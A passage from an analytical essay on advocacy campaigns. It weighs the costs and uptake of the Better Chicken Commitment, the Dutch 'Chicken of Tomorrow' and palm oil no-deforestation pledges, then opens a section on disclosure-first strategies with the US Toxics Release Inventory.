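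However, winning a cheap demand does not lower the cost of meeting the next one. Open Philanthropy reports that campaigners had hoped their long work on eggs would speed up progress on meat chickens more than it has. Suppose a campaign threatens a restaurant chain with $5 million in lost sales. If the chain cares only about money, it will accept a change that costs $2 million and refuse one that costs $20 million. To win the expensive change, the campaigners would have to threaten at least four times as much in lost sales.

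## Better lives for meat chickens, the costlier second cycle

More than 400 companies in Europe and more than 230 in the United States have signed the Better Chicken Commitment since campaigners turned to meat chickens in 2016. The pledge combines several fairly cheap changes with an expensive one, a switch to slower-growing breeds.

European groups agreed on a shared version, known as the European Chicken Commitment. Faunalytics' *The Impact Of The European Chicken Commitment* dates their coalition of 30 organisations to 2016, while Compassion in World Farming's *Mitigating economic and environmental impacts is critical to delivering better welfare* (2024) dates it to 2017.

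### Six promises in one pledge

A company that signs the British version of the Better Chicken Commitment promises that by 2026 its suppliers will meet six requirements for all its fresh, frozen and processed chicken.

1. **Law.** Follow EU animal welfare law, wherever the chicken comes from.
2. **Space.** Keep no more than 30 kg of live birds per square metre, which is about eleven full-grown chickens. EU law allows up to 42 kg.
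3. **Breed.** Use a breed from an approved list, or one that passes a welfare test designed by the RSPCA, a British animal charity.
4. **Living conditions.** Provide natural light, perches, things to peck at and cleaner air, and use no cages.
5. **Slaughter.** Stun birds with gas, or with an electrical method that doesn't involve hanging them upside down while conscious.
6. **Checking.** Let outside auditors inspect, and publish progress every year.

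Companies that signed after 2023 can agree a later deadline with one of the campaigning groups. The American version has a similar space limit, and Compassion in World Farming's *The US Better Chicken Commitment* specifies, among other things, three inches of litter and six hours of continuous darkness a day. American signatories had until 2024 to change space, living conditions and slaughter, and until 2026 to change breeds, according to Faunalytics' *Corporations Report On Chicken Welfare Improvements*. The later date for breeds suggests that campaigners expected that change to take longest.

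They also care about it most. World Animal Protection's *18 companies drop the Better Chicken Commitment* explains that today's birds reach slaughter weight in just over a month, before their bones and hearts can cope with the weight. Many struggle to stand and sit in their own waste, which burns their skin. Perches are little use to birds that can barely walk. McKenna's *Unbuilding the Chicken of Tomorrow* traces these birds to a 1948 American breeding contest. The winner's chickens weighed three to four pounds after twelve weeks, whereas American meat chickens now average 6.6 pounds at 47 days.

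### What a slower chicken costs

Wageningen University & Research's *Impact of the European Chicken Commitment (ECC) broiler production system* compares two chicken breeds on a Dutch farm, both slaughtered at 2.8 kg. The conventional Ross 308 takes 42 days to grow and eats about 4.3 kg of feed. The slower-growing Hubbard Redbro takes 49 days and eats about 5 kg. Farmers need a week to clean the barn between flocks, so each slower flock occupies the barn for 56 days instead of 49. Changing the breed therefore adds about 14% to both feed and barn time. The space limit then cuts the number of birds per square metre from 20.7 to 14.6.

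| Dutch farm costs | Eurocents per kg of live bird |
|---|---|
| Conventional chicken | 103.7 |
| Extra housing | +7.4 |
| Extra feed | +6.8 |
| Extra labour | +2.7 |
| Other extra costs | +4.0 |
| Better Chicken Commitment | 124.6 |

These figures are for a farmer who sends some of the flock to slaughter a week early to make room for the rest. The commitment discourages this but allows it once. Without the early slaughter, the cost rises to 131.5 cents.

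Housing and labour add more to costs than feed does, and Wageningen attributes both increases mainly to the lower density. Giving the birds more space therefore costs a Dutch farm at least as much as changing the breed, so it is surprising that so many companies have accepted the space limit but refused to change the breed.

Part of the explanation is that British farms typically kept 38 kg of birds per square metre rather than 42, so they needed a smaller reduction. A farmer can also give birds more space just by ordering fewer chicks, and can go back to the old number if the buyer changes its mind. Switching to a new breed also involves breeding companies, hatcheries and slaughterhouses. McKenna points out that the industry plans everything from feed deliveries to the design of slaughter lines around birds that grow to the same size at the same rate.

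Slower-growing birds also yield less meat for their weight. Gittins, Douglas and Townsend (2024), in *Costs and implications of the European Chicken Commitment in the EU*, assumed that meat makes up 50% of a slower-growing bird's live weight and 56% of a conventional one's. They worked for AVEC, the European poultry trade association, and estimated that the whole commitment raises costs by 37.5% per kilogram of meat. Wageningen's average for six countries is 19.4%. Much of the gap comes from the choice of bird, because Gittins and colleagues assumed one that takes 51 days to reach 2.7 kg.

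A restaurant meal with 250 grams of chicken meat would cost about 12 cents more to produce on Wageningen's figures, and about 19 cents more on the trade association's. Few diners would notice either increase, but a chain that sells little except chicken would pay roughly 19% to 38% more for its main ingredient.

### Which parts companies adopted

Compassion in World Farming tracks companies' progress in an annual report called ChickenTrack. In the United States, only 12 of the 220 companies that had pledged were reporting their progress by January 2022, although the pledge requires all of them to. Most of those 12 said nearly all their chickens already met the standards for space and living conditions. The National Provisioner later reported that nine American companies had made progress since the 2022 edition of ChickenTrack on every part of the pledge, including breed.

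The European reports are more detailed. The table combines results for 93 large companies from Compassion in World Farming's *ChickenTrack 2024* (2025) with the next year's results for 107 companies, as reported in Ethical Marketing News' *ChickenTrack 2025 Shows Steady Progress on Broiler Welfare*.

| Criterion | Companies reporting under 20% in 2024 | Companies reporting 100% in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
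| Gas stunning | 10 | 8 |
| Natural light | 17 | 10 |
| Perches and pecking materials | 20 | 9 |
| Space | 30 | 8 |
| Slower-growing breeds | 35 | at least 3 |

According to the 2025 report, 36 companies had changed the breed of less than 10% of their chickens, and 17 had changed none. One of those 17 was Compass Group, whose American business had quickly matched Aramark's pledge. Overall progress is probably worse, since 31 of the 107 companies reported nothing, and companies with good results have more reason to publish them.

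Some companies changed breeds quickly. Nine had reached at least 50% by 2025, up from three a year earlier. The British grocer Waitrose went from 14% to 100% in a year. So a buyer willing to pay could get the birds, at least at the scale of one mid-sized supermarket chain.

The gap between the cheap changes and the expensive one, slower-growing breeds, is clearest in Britain. Since Sainsbury's limited the stocking density for its fresh chicken to 30 kg per square metre in 2023, seven more of the twelve major supermarkets have done the same. *THL UK's reflections on the Sustainable Chicken Forum* (Archer-Zeff and Chappell-Bates, 2026) estimates that about 80% of British production now meets that limit, and that around 95% of chickens have natural light and something to perch on or peck at. In 2017 the vast majority had neither. Over the same period, slower-growing breeds rose only from 4 or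 5% of chickens to about 10%, and the restaurant industry puts the current figure at 5%.

Hundreds of millions of birds a year have gained from these changes. But supermarkets can now advertise better chicken without changing the breed. The Grocer's *Supermarkets reluctant to sign up to Better Chicken Commitment, NGO warns* reports Compassion in World Farming's complaint that supermarkets won't "invest in the next step".

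### Eight companies leave together

KFC was the first of the big British chains to retreat. Poultry News reports that it admitted it would miss the 2026 deadline because suppliers could not provide enough slower-growing birds. It said it would adopt the space limit but keep its conventional breeds.

On 19 February 2026, according to The Caterer, eight restaurant companies announced that they were giving up the commitment. Together they own or run 18 brands in Britain, including KFC, Nando's, Burger King, Pizza Hut and Wagamama. They formed the Sustainable Chicken Forum, whose members promise to keep improving welfare and reporting on it but do not have to change breeds.

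Footprint's *Chick n mix* reports that Nando's had reached 92% on space, and Compassion in World Farming's *Tell Nando's to stop serving Frankenchickens* acknowledges that the chain had also met four of the six criteria. Nando's had carried out the cheaper promises and withdrew when only the expensive one remained. Burger King UK, by contrast, was below 20% on every criterion that applies to farms. Its pledge had been decoupled from its practice for years, and its withdrawal mostly formalized that gap.

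The companies gave their reasons in *Hospitality industry launches sustainable chicken forum to drive welfare and sustainability progress*, a press release from their trade body, UKHospitality. They said slower-growing breeds produce 24.4% more greenhouse gas emissions and need 34.5% more water, and that adopting them across Europe could cut poultry production by as much as 44%. They added that bird flu had already reduced supply while demand was at a record high.

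All three percentages come from the study for the poultry trade association. Campaigners reply in The Humane League UK's *Sustaining Suffering* that emissions would rise by 11%, which is also Wageningen's estimate per kilogram of meat. Wageningen's comparison is more independent, but its figures still support the companies' claim that slower-growing chickens are worse for the climate. In Poultry World's *Animal welfare group clashes with European poultry trade organisation*, Tracey Jones of Compassion in World Farming accepts that costs rise and that the environmental impact may too, but says farmers can reduce both.

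The 44% figure is misleading. It measures the fall in meat produced per square metre of barn, and part of that fall comes from keeping fewer birds in the same space. KFC had said it would do that anyway, and Nando's had nearly finished doing it.

The companies' argument about barn space is better, and it supports the lock-in claim. British farmers have already reduced the number of birds in each barn, and UKHospitality says that planning authorities frequently reject the larger farms needed to make up the difference. A slower-growing breed would reduce output again. If the companies are right, giving the birds more space used up spare capacity that farmers needed to change the breed, so winning the easier criterion made the harder one more expensive. The companies have an interest in saying this, and they contributed to the shortage. The Humane League UK found that seven of the eight had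 announced expansion plans within the previous year.

Some of the campaigners' figures are also doubtful. The Humane League UK estimates that the eight companies' decision will affect 479 million birds a year. But Compassion in World Farming's *Tell KFC to stop serving Frankenchickens* puts KFC's purchases in Britain and Ireland at around 40 million, so the other seven would have to buy more than 60 million each on average. The Humane League UK also calculates that giving up fast-growing breeds would cost the average shopper 46 pence a week. That is a fair answer to worries about household budgets, but a chicken restaurant would bear far more of the cost than an average shopper.

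In Plant Based News' *Frankenchickens*, the campaigning group Anima International says the decision was "about money and nothing else". Money was surely a large part of it. Compassion in World Farming had offered companies extra time, so the 2026 deadline alone cannot explain why they left.

The pledge had spread quickly because companies matched their competitors, and matching also protected them when they abandoned it as a group. Campaigners usually win by making one chain look worse than its competitors, which is much harder when so many competitors break the same promise on the same day.

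Campaigners have since returned to public pressure. Compassion in World Farming is asking supporters to email the heads of KFC and Nando's, and it reminds KFC that its boss called the pledge "the right thing to do" in 2019. KFC has kept the commitment in many other countries, but that may not mean much. Ingredients Network's *Animal welfare standards remain a worry* reported in April 2025 that only 2.5% of the chicken bought by KFC's European outlets came from slower-growing breeds. *Pret faces growing backlash over use of ‘frankenchickens’* (West, 2026) reports that animal rights groups protested against the sandwich chain Pret a Manger in October 2026 over its fast-growing chickens. The groups campaigned about breed even though Pret had fully met the space limit.

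Other campaigners have turned to the law. World Animal Protection, which persuaded KFC and Nando's to sign, now says voluntary commitments are not enough and wants the government to ban fast-growing breeds. Denmark may ban them first. Nine Danish parties have pledged to work towards a ban, according to Restaurant Online's *Denmark is moving to ban frankenchickens. UK food businesses should take note* (2026), an article by Anima's chief executive. A ban would stop Danish farmers from undercutting one another with cheaper birds, but it might not stop foreign farmers from undercutting them.

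### The Dutch "Chicken of Tomorrow"

Dutch supermarkets have gone much further on breed than British ones, though they began with a weaker standard. In 2013 Dutch producers and retailers planned to replace the ordinary chicken in supermarkets with a slightly better one, the Chicken of Tomorrow. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Valuing sustainability* (2015) reports that the new chickens would live for 45 days instead of 40, with 19 birds per square metre instead of 21. Every supermarket would have switched, so none would have lost customers to a competitor selling the cheaper bird.

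In 2015 the Dutch competition authority, ACM, blocked the supermarkets' agreement to stop selling ordinary chicken. ACM's *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition* argues that many consumers would pay more for better chicken if they knew how farmers had produced it, so supermarkets did not need to agree to remove the ordinary kind. It also argues that consumers did not value this particular improvement enough to justify the restriction. ACM's later *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable* called the plan "a bad deal for chickens and consumers".

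Supermarkets then improved their chicken separately. ACM later found, in *Welfare of today's chicken and that of the 'Chicken of Tomorrow'*, that the faster-growing breeds had practically disappeared from the shelves. The campaigning group Wakker Dier kept pressing for more. In August 2021 it announced that Boni, the last supermarket chain to hold out, had promised that all its fresh chicken would have at least one star from the Beter Leven ("Better Life") label by the end of 2023. NL Times' *No more factory farm chickens in Dutch supermarkets by end 2023* (2021) reports that one-star chickens grow more slowly and have more space, daylight and a covered outdoor area.

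ACM's chairman, Martijn Snoep, took this as proof that the supermarkets had never needed an agreement. That fits the lock-in claim, because a binding deal might have made the weak standard permanent, while blocking it left supermarkets free to compete on welfare. But Snoep was judging his own agency's decision. Wageningen University & Research's *Five questions about chicken meat in supermarkets* treats the weak standard as a useful step because it included some features of the Beter Leven label and showed that the industry could change its methods quickly. Both accounts could be right, since the standard gave farmers practice and the ruling stopped supermarkets from agreeing to go no further.

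Another difference was that the Dutch first step included a slower-growing breed, while British supermarkets began by giving chickens more space. The Chicken of Tomorrow grew only a little more slowly than an ordinary chicken, but farmers, hatcheries and slaughterhouses still had to start working with a different bird. Moving to an even slower breed then meant going further with a change they had already begun. British suppliers learned nothing about slower breeds from their first step.

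The label probably mattered too. The Dutch Society for the Protection of Animals awards the stars, which appear on the packet. A supermarket that pays for better chicken can therefore show shoppers what they are getting, whereas restaurant customers don't see the packet.

The Dutch promise also covered fewer products and had a shorter deadline. Ingredients Network's *Dutch supermarkets will sell only free-range chicken in 2023* (2021) notes that it left out frozen chicken and products such as soup, which could still use fast-growing birds. Boni gave itself a little over two years, and its director said the chain had only been waiting for suppliers to confirm they could deliver. The British companies promised to change all their chicken, some of them many years in advance, before they knew whether anyone could supply it.

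The promise did not apply to restaurants, so this evidence doesn't show whether a Dutch KFC would have behaved any better than the British one. It is more relevant to British supermarkets, most of which have gone no further than the space limit.

### Whether the egg pledges helped

The Humane League UK acknowledges, in a piece by Archer-Zeff and Chappell-Bates, that it was too optimistic about how fast companies would change breeds and should have been more careful about using its cage-free work as a "like-for-like template".

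They list several reasons why eggs were easier. British campaigners had objected to cages since the 1960s, and EU law has required egg boxes to state how farmers keep their hens since 2004. A company could report on eggs with a single number, while the chicken pledge had six criteria, and some companies found that they didn't know where their chicken came from. The chicken meat industry also has about three times the egg industry's budget and a powerful trade body.

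The public also knew much less about the problem. Of 754 people in Britain the charity surveyed in January 2026, 83% said chicken welfare was important to what they bought, but only 37% said they had heard of the issue of fast-growing chickens. The charity estimates that at most 17% try to avoid buying them. A company that gives up its breed promise therefore risks less than one that goes back to caged eggs.

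So the egg campaign did some harm, because campaigners learned from it that companies would sign a distant promise under pressure and then mostly keep it. This is not the harm the lock-in claim predicts. None of the reasons the eight companies gave for leaving involved eggs, and there is no sign that they felt they had already done enough for chickens, though they might not have said so if they had. Archer-Zeff and Chappell-Bates now wish they had started checking on companies much earlier, and they plan to spend the coming year making the public care about breed.

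The egg campaign also gave the groups the staff, contacts and reputation they needed to approach hundreds of companies about a second issue, which probably explains much of why companies signed so quickly. It seems to have done very little to make them change breeds after signing, because it did not make slower-growing chickens cheaper.

A better test would compare companies that had already made an egg pledge with similar companies that had not, and see which improved conditions for more of their chickens, although selection bias could still distort the result. It is hard to know what the campaign groups would have achieved without the egg campaign. They might have asked for slower breeds sooner and prepared the public better, or they might have been too small for a company like KFC to answer. Archer-Zeff and Chappell-Bates think British chickens would probably not have the extra space and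 daylight they now have without sustained campaigning, and the groups behind it had grown largely through their work on eggs.

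## Palm oil, from certification to no-deforestation pledges

Food and cosmetics companies put palm oil in a large share of their products. Most of it comes from Indonesia and Malaysia, where growers have cleared rainforest and drained peat swamps to plant oil palms. In the 2000s companies and environmental groups agreed on a weak standard for the industry, and from 2013 the biggest traders made much stronger promises. Campaigners may have won those promises without building on the earlier standard.

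### A standard that growers would sign

The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), founded in 2004, brings together growers, traders, food manufacturers and some environmental groups to negotiate a common standard. Outside auditors certify the plantations and mills that meet it. By 2017 they had certified about a fifth of the world's palm oil.

For land planted after November 2005, the standard barred growers from clearing primary forest or areas of "high conservation value", such as the habitat of rare species. Growers could still clear forest that loggers had already thinned or damaged. Members revised the standard in 2013 but still did not fully prohibit planting on peat, which releases large amounts of carbon when drained and then often catches fire.

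Critics called this greenwashing. Growers did not have to publish the boundaries of the areas they had promised to protect, so nobody could check those areas by satellite. Campaigners also doubted the auditors. A company could join the RSPO long before it certified anything. *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* (Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues, 2017) found that only 34 of the 59 member companies in its data had certified even one Indonesian plantation.

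### What certification did for forests

Carlson and colleagues used satellite images to follow 2,331 Indonesian plantations from 2001 to 2015. They matched certified plantations with uncertified ones that had a similar history, then compared the two groups after certification. The certified plantations lost 6.6% of their forest a year, a third less than the estimated 9.8% they would have lost without certification. Certification had no detectable effect on peatland clearing or fires.

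A one-third reduction is respectable, but it applied to very little forest. Companies tended to certify their oldest plantations first, and by 2015 certified land held less than 1% of the forest left in Indonesian oil palm plantations. Certification saved about 21 square kilometres of forest in total. By 2015, certified plantations had lost 84% of the forest they had in 2000, compared with 38% for uncertified ones. About 97% of the clearing on certified plantations took place before their owners applied for a certificate.

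Some owners may have hurried to clear land before the rules applied. When Carlson and colleagues matched plantations only on their history up to 2003, before the RSPO existed, they found that future certificate holders cleared 36% more than their matches four to eight years before certification. With this matching, the drop after certification was too small to distinguish from chance. The early clearing may reflect the normal timetable for building a plantation, but a company would also clear early if it expected a rule that protected only the forest still standing.

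### From a chocolate bar to the largest trader

In March 2010 Greenpeace released a mock advertisement in which an office worker bites into a Kit Kat and finds an orangutan's finger. Greenpeace accused Nestlé, Kit Kat's maker, of using palm oil from Sinar Mas, an Indonesian group that was clearing orangutan habitat. Unilever had already cancelled a $30 million annual contract with Sinar Mas, according to Greenpeace Canada's *Nestlé drives rainforest destruction*. Nestlé denied buying from the group and said it would ask its supplier, the trader Cargill, to investigate, according to an article in the Malaysian Palm Oil Board's *Palm News* (2026).

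Two months later Nestlé promised to exclude any supplier that owned or managed "high risk plantations or farms linked to deforestation", in the words of Greenpeace's *Nestle to stop using products from rainforest destruction*. The promise went further than the RSPO standard because it applied whether or not a supplier had a certificate.

Greenpeace then concentrated on Golden Agri-Resources, the palm oil arm of Sinar Mas and the largest palm oil company in Indonesia. Burger King dropped the company as a supplier in September 2010, and the RSPO criticised it the same month. Golden Agri-Resources adopted a forest conservation plan in February 2011, according to Greenpeace's *Giant Indonesian palm oil company announces plan to halt forest destruction* (2011).

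The largest target was Wilmar, a Singapore company that processed or traded more than 45% of the world's palm oil, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Wilmar commits to deforestation-free palm oil* (2013). In June 2013 smoke from forest fires choked Singapore, and the American campaigner Glenn Hurowitz went on television to blame Wilmar. Its chief executive, Kuok Khoon Hong, wrote to him to complain, and the two began to meet. Scott Poynton, whose organisation The Forest Trust had helped Nestlé and Golden Agri-Resources write their policies, joined the talks. Grist's *48 hours that changed the future of rainforests* describes the negotiations in detail.

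Wilmar's sustainability chief, Jeremy Goon, estimated that Kuok had made up his mind by July or August. But Kuok wanted the other companies in the RSPO to sign too, and at least three refused. Unilever, his most important customer, also preferred an industry-wide agreement and opposed Wilmar acting alone. In late November Kuok said he would sign only if Cargill and another trader, Musim Mas, did the same. Poynton argued that this condition would give the least willing company a veto. Over dinner on 4 December, Kuok offered to sign if Unilever would back him. Wilmar published its policy the next day, and within a year every other major trader had followed.

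The participants disagree about what changed Kuok's mind. Hurowitz had sent him a photograph of protesters outside the headquarters of Kellogg's, a Wilmar customer, and warned that every other customer could expect the same. Goon said this had "very little to do with" the decision, which Kuok had already made in principle. Grist could not interview Kuok. The campaigners had an interest in crediting the pressure and the company in denying it, but in both accounts Kuok was reluctant to move before his competitors.

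### How a promise reaches growers who never made one

Palm oil from many plantations and mills passes through a small number of refiners. Stigler, Grabs and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector achieve high compliance*, counted 2,644 Indonesian plantations and 1,222 mills, but only 32 companies that own refineries. Certification binds only the growers who apply for it, but a refiner's policy can bind everyone who wants to sell to that refiner, including growers who never wanted a certificate.

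Wilmar's *No Deforestation, No Peat, No Exploitation Policy* (2013) gave its name to this kind of pledge. It covers all of Wilmar's operations and outside suppliers. It sorts vegetation into six classes and allows planting on only two, scrub and cleared land. The youngest growth it protects is forest that has been growing back for about ten years. It also forbids new planting on peat of any depth. Suppliers had until the end of 2015 to comply in full, and Wilmar said it would stop buying from serious violators that did not promptly correct their violations.

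Of the plantations that Stigler and colleagues could trace, 46% supplied mills whose owners had made a no-deforestation pledge, while 86% produced oil bought by refiners that had made one.

Wilmar had to build much of the system after signing. By mid-2014 it had met more than 200 suppliers and was still mapping its supply chain, according to its progress report (Wilmar, 2014). The threat to stop buying changed some growers' behaviour. Eco-Business' *Consumer pressure to ditch deforestation begins to reach Indonesia's oil palm* reports that Eagle High Plantations and Austindo Nusantara Jaya suspended work in contested areas in 2016 after buyers intervened. But two years later the refiner IFFCO dropped Austindo as a repeat offender.

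Enforcement is difficult because mills and refiners change partners often. Stigler and colleagues found that a link between a mill and a refiner had only a 47% chance of lasting from one year to the next, so a supplier that loses one buyer can often find another. Five years after Wilmar's pledge, Greenpeace's *Final Countdown* (2018) accused the company of buying from more destructive producers than most of its competitors.

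The policies nevertheless spread to most of the industry. *NDPE Policies Cover 83% of Palm Oil Refineries; Implementation at 78%* (ten Kate, Kuepper and Piotrowski, 2020) found that the policies covered 74% of refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia in 2017 and 83% in April 2020. The 78% figure includes only refiners that disclosed their suppliers and ran a system for handling complaints.

In late 2018 the RSPO tightened its standard to protect forests that store a lot of carbon, including some that the old rules had let growers clear. Carlson had pointed out a year earlier that the old standard was not enough for companies with zero-deforestation commitments (Mongabay, *Study*, 2017). The traders' stronger pledges had therefore made the certificate less useful to buyers, which gave the RSPO a reason to strengthen it.

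### Whether the pledges saved any forest

Deforestation in Indonesian oil palm plantations fell sharply after 2012, just as companies began to make these pledges. Stigler and colleagues tested whether the pledges caused the fall. They compared plantations linked to companies with and without a pledge, before the pledges (2001 to 2012) and once companies were fully carrying them out (2018 to 2020). If the pledges worked, clearing should have fallen further on plantations linked to a company with a pledge. The table gives average yearly deforestation for palm oil, in per cent.

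| Type of plantation | Number | 2001–2012 | 2018–2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill owner has a pledge | 328 | 7.10 | 0.48 | −6.63 |
| Mill owner has no pledge | 164 | 7.12 | 0.62 | −6.50 |
| Main buyer has a pledge | 204 | 8.42 | 0.42 | −8.00 |
| Main buyer has no pledge | 27 | 9.56 | 1.06 | −8.50 |

Companies mostly kept their pledges, but clearing fell almost as much where there was no pledge. The difference between mill owners with and without a pledge was 0.12 points, far too small to distinguish from zero. The comparison by buyer is less reliable because it includes only 27 plantations without a pledge, and the two groups' clearing trends already differed before 2013.

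Of the three explanations Stigler and colleagues offer for the general fall, the simplest is that growers had little forest left to clear. By 2012 it covered only about a tenth of the land in either group. Another is that palm oil was much cheaper from 2018 to 2020 than before 2013, so new plantations were less likely to be profitable. When prices rose in 2021, clearing did not increase the following year, though growers may need more than a year to restart.

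The third explanation is government policy. Indonesia stopped granting new concessions in primary forest and peatland in 2011, banned the clearing of deep peat in 2016, and suspended new oil palm permits from 2018 to 2021. Critics say the government enforced these rules poorly. The study covers only concessions that companies already held, and the moratoria on new concessions cannot directly explain why companies cleared less land there. Prices and the lack of remaining forest are probably better explanations for that decline.

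The study could also have missed a real effect. A grower with no pledge might have stopped clearing forest to keep its chances of selling to the many refiners that had one. That would have saved forest but made the two groups look alike. The supply records also begin only in 2018, so nobody can be sure which plantations the pledges reached between 2013 and 2017, when most of the fall happened. Stigler and colleagues repeated the test with plantations less likely to feel this indirect pressure, and found either no effect or a result they did not trust.

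In the Stockholm Environment Institute's *Palm oil deforestation falls in Indonesia*, team member Robert Heilmayr had earlier seen "the first clear evidence of a link" between pledges and lower deforestation risk. That analysis showed the largest declines in supply chains with pledges. The newer study adds a comparison over time with similar plantations without pledges, so it is better evidence on whether pledges caused the declines.

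Pledges may matter more where there is still forest to clear. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Hit-and-miss 'no deforestation' policies for palm oil show need for support* estimates that clearing in the heavily forested provinces of Papua and West Papua fell to about half of what it would otherwise have been. That estimate relies on a forecast of what growers would have done, which is weaker evidence than a comparison group. But Stigler also expects the pledges to have more effect when pressure on forests rises. So far, these companies have kept their promise not to clear forest, but in years when clearing it would often have been unprofitable.

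### Other buyers and hidden owners

According to Mongabay's *Loopholes undermine palm oil industry's antideforestation pledges* (2026), companies and farmers cleared 31,073 hectares of Indonesian forest for palm oil in 2025, up slightly from 30,956 in 2024. Large companies clear much less than they did in the mid-2010s, but some buyers that call their supply chains deforestation-free still receive oil from freshly cleared land.

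Growers can also sell to refiners without a no-deforestation policy. India imported 10.8 million tonnes of crude palm oil in 2019, and such refiners used 71% of it. Some of this oil came from exporters that had policies, so ten Kate and colleagues estimate that neither an exporter's nor a refiner's policy covered between 2.8 and 5.5 million tonnes. Indonesia's government created another outlet by promoting palm oil diesel without setting environmental conditions for the refiners that make it. In 2020 it assigned 19% of this production to three refiners without effective policies.

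These outlets weaken a buyer's threat to stop buying, but their existence doesn't prove that the pledges pushed deforestation elsewhere. Stigler and colleagues think such leakage was probably small, because the pledges don't seem to have reduced clearing by much.

A company can also appear to keep its pledge while its owners clear forest through another firm. The Gecko Project's *Chasing Shadows* reports extensive evidence that First Resources, a large producer that had publicly committed to conserving forests, secretly controlled a network of companies that were destroying them. Ten Kate and colleagues had listed First Resources among the refiners carrying out their policies, because it disclosed its suppliers and handled complaints. In 2025, the RSPO dismissed a complaint about First Resources' relationships with the companies in the network. Mongabay reports that companies linked to the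 Fangiono family, including First Resources, accounted for about a third of Indonesia's palm oil deforestation that year.

Small farmers are harder still to reach. They grow between a third and two-fifths of Indonesia's palm oil, and village collectors mix their fruit before it reaches a mill. Hidayat, Dharmawan and colleagues surveyed 1,541 farm households and found that few knew about the pledges, so the pledges are unlikely to change what most of them plant.

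### Whether certification helped or got in the way

Some of the tools the traders later used came from the RSPO. Wilmar's policy relies on the RSPO's rules for identifying areas of high conservation value and its advice on managing existing plantations on peat. The RSPO also required certified growers to publish maps of their plantations, which the industry usually kept secret. But the method for identifying carbon-rich forest came from separate research that began in 2011, and Wilmar still had to trace its own suppliers. Some companies also copied the RSPO's weak definition of a corporate group, which can leave out firms that the same family owns separately.

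Certification was responsible for at most part of the nine years between the founding of the RSPO and Wilmar's pledge. The clearest delay lasted about four months in 2013, when Kuok had already decided what he wanted to do but was seeking agreement among RSPO members. The RSPO may have caused a longer delay by giving food companies an easy answer to their critics, but Unilever still dropped Sinar Mas in 2009, and Greenpeace still attacked Nestlé the following year.

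Even a short delay could have meant losing a lot of forest. Between 2001 and 2012, plantations whose owners later made pledges lost half of the forest they had in 2000. A strong pledge in 2005 would have covered far more forest than one in 2013.

Pressure on a few large companies best explains the timing of the pledges. In *No Deforestation*, Poynton recalls using Nestlé's policy as the framework for Golden Agri-Resources and later drafting Wilmar's policy. He dismisses certification as "narrow and ineffective". The campaigners worked in steps, taking the same strong demand from a food brand to a grower and then to a trader, rather than asking one company for a little and then for more.

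Wilmar was also unusually exposed to pressure from Western customers. Mongabay's *A decade of stopping deforestation* (2023), a commentary from the campaigners' side, explains that the Asian traders wanted to sell more valuable products in rich countries, which gave Western customers more influence than their share of purchases suggested. A trader that sold only cooking oil in India would have had less reason to meet those customers' demands.

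Brazilian soy is a rough comparison for palm oil. In 2006 the main soy traders agreed to stop buying soy from newly cleared land in the Amazon, without first going through years of certification. Stigler and colleagues cite research finding that the agreement reduced deforestation, although some clearing may have moved elsewhere. Brazil's government was also cracking down on illegal clearing at the time, so the two cases differ in more than the order of demands. But the soy agreement shows that an industry with a few dominant traders can start with the stronger promise.

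### The European law

The European Union is about to make a similar promise compulsory. Its deforestation regulation requires companies that sell palm oil and six other commodities in the EU to prove, using the coordinates of the land, that nobody cleared forest after 2020 to produce them. After two delays, it is due to apply to large and medium-sized companies from 30 December 2026 and to most smaller ones from 30 June 2027, according to *EU deforestation deadline puts coffee traceability to the test* (Mercer, 2026).

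Most industrial plantations in Indonesia should pass, because their owners cleared the forest long before the cut-off date. Proving it will be harder, since mills crush fruit from many suppliers together. The research firm Sustainalytics examined 17 large palm oil buyers and found that 65% did not regularly audit their suppliers.

Companies that had already paid for tracing had a reason to support the law, because it would impose the same expense on their competitors. Sustainalytics argued that such early movers could gain an advantage. In Coman-Hidy's account of the egg campaigns, companies with pledges stop fighting legislation, so we would expect the same here. But this incentive does not establish that they lobbied for the law. A company that had made the pledge without learning where its palm fruit came from had good reason to welcome both delays.

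## Disclosure as the first demand, in pollution, banking and AI

Palm oil buyers could not keep a promise to protect forests until they knew which plantations supplied them. In other industries, campaigners often ask for information first and a promise later. Publishing what it emits, lends or tests does not commit a company to change anything, so it has less reason to refuse. Campaigners hope the published facts will later help them win limits on what the company does.

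This strategy has four steps, and each depends on conditions that may not hold.

1. Companies agree to disclose because it is cheap. They must already have the information, or be able to estimate it, and must not expect it to embarrass them much.
2. Disclosure produces data that outsiders can compare. Companies must report the same things in the same units, and somebody must be able to catch false figures.
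3. Outsiders rank the companies and shame the worst. They need staff to analyse the data and an audience with some power over the companies, such as investors or neighbours. The ranking must also reflect the actual harm, or companies will improve their position without reducing it.
4. The ranking makes a binding rule possible, by showing legislators that the problem is bigger than they thought or that some companies already do much better than others. Legislators must also have the authority and the votes to act.

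The first step, disclosure, conflicts with the later ones because companies want to keep secret any data that could shame them. A disclosure rule they readily accept may therefore be too weak to hurt them. The strategy works best when companies underestimate how damaging their own figures will be.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

Two years after the Bhopal disaster, the US Congress passed a law on chemical emergencies. It included a last-minute requirement that few people noticed, according to *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001). Manufacturers had to report annually how many pounds of each listed chemical their individual plants released into the air, water and land. Most of these releases were legal. Neither the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nor most environmental groups took much interest in the proposal, because publishing figures seemed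 weak compared with pollution limits backed by penalties.

In 1985 the congressman Henry Waxman estimated that 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals went into the air each year, and industry called this paranoia. The companies' own first reports later added up to 2.7 billion pounds.

Every plant used the same form, so journalists and campaigners could list the top polluters in the country or in a single county. Graham and Miller found that executives who responded mainly wanted to get off the list before it next came out. In 1998 the campaign group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website where people could enter a zip code and rank the polluters nearby. Almost immediately, the head of the chemical manufacturers' association warned members that they would have to make further cuts.

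The rankings were good at getting companies to make easy changes. Reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999, but they fell by 37% in the first five years and by only 10% in the next five. EPA officials explained that companies had made the quick, inexpensive changes first, and that a growing economy then made further cuts harder.

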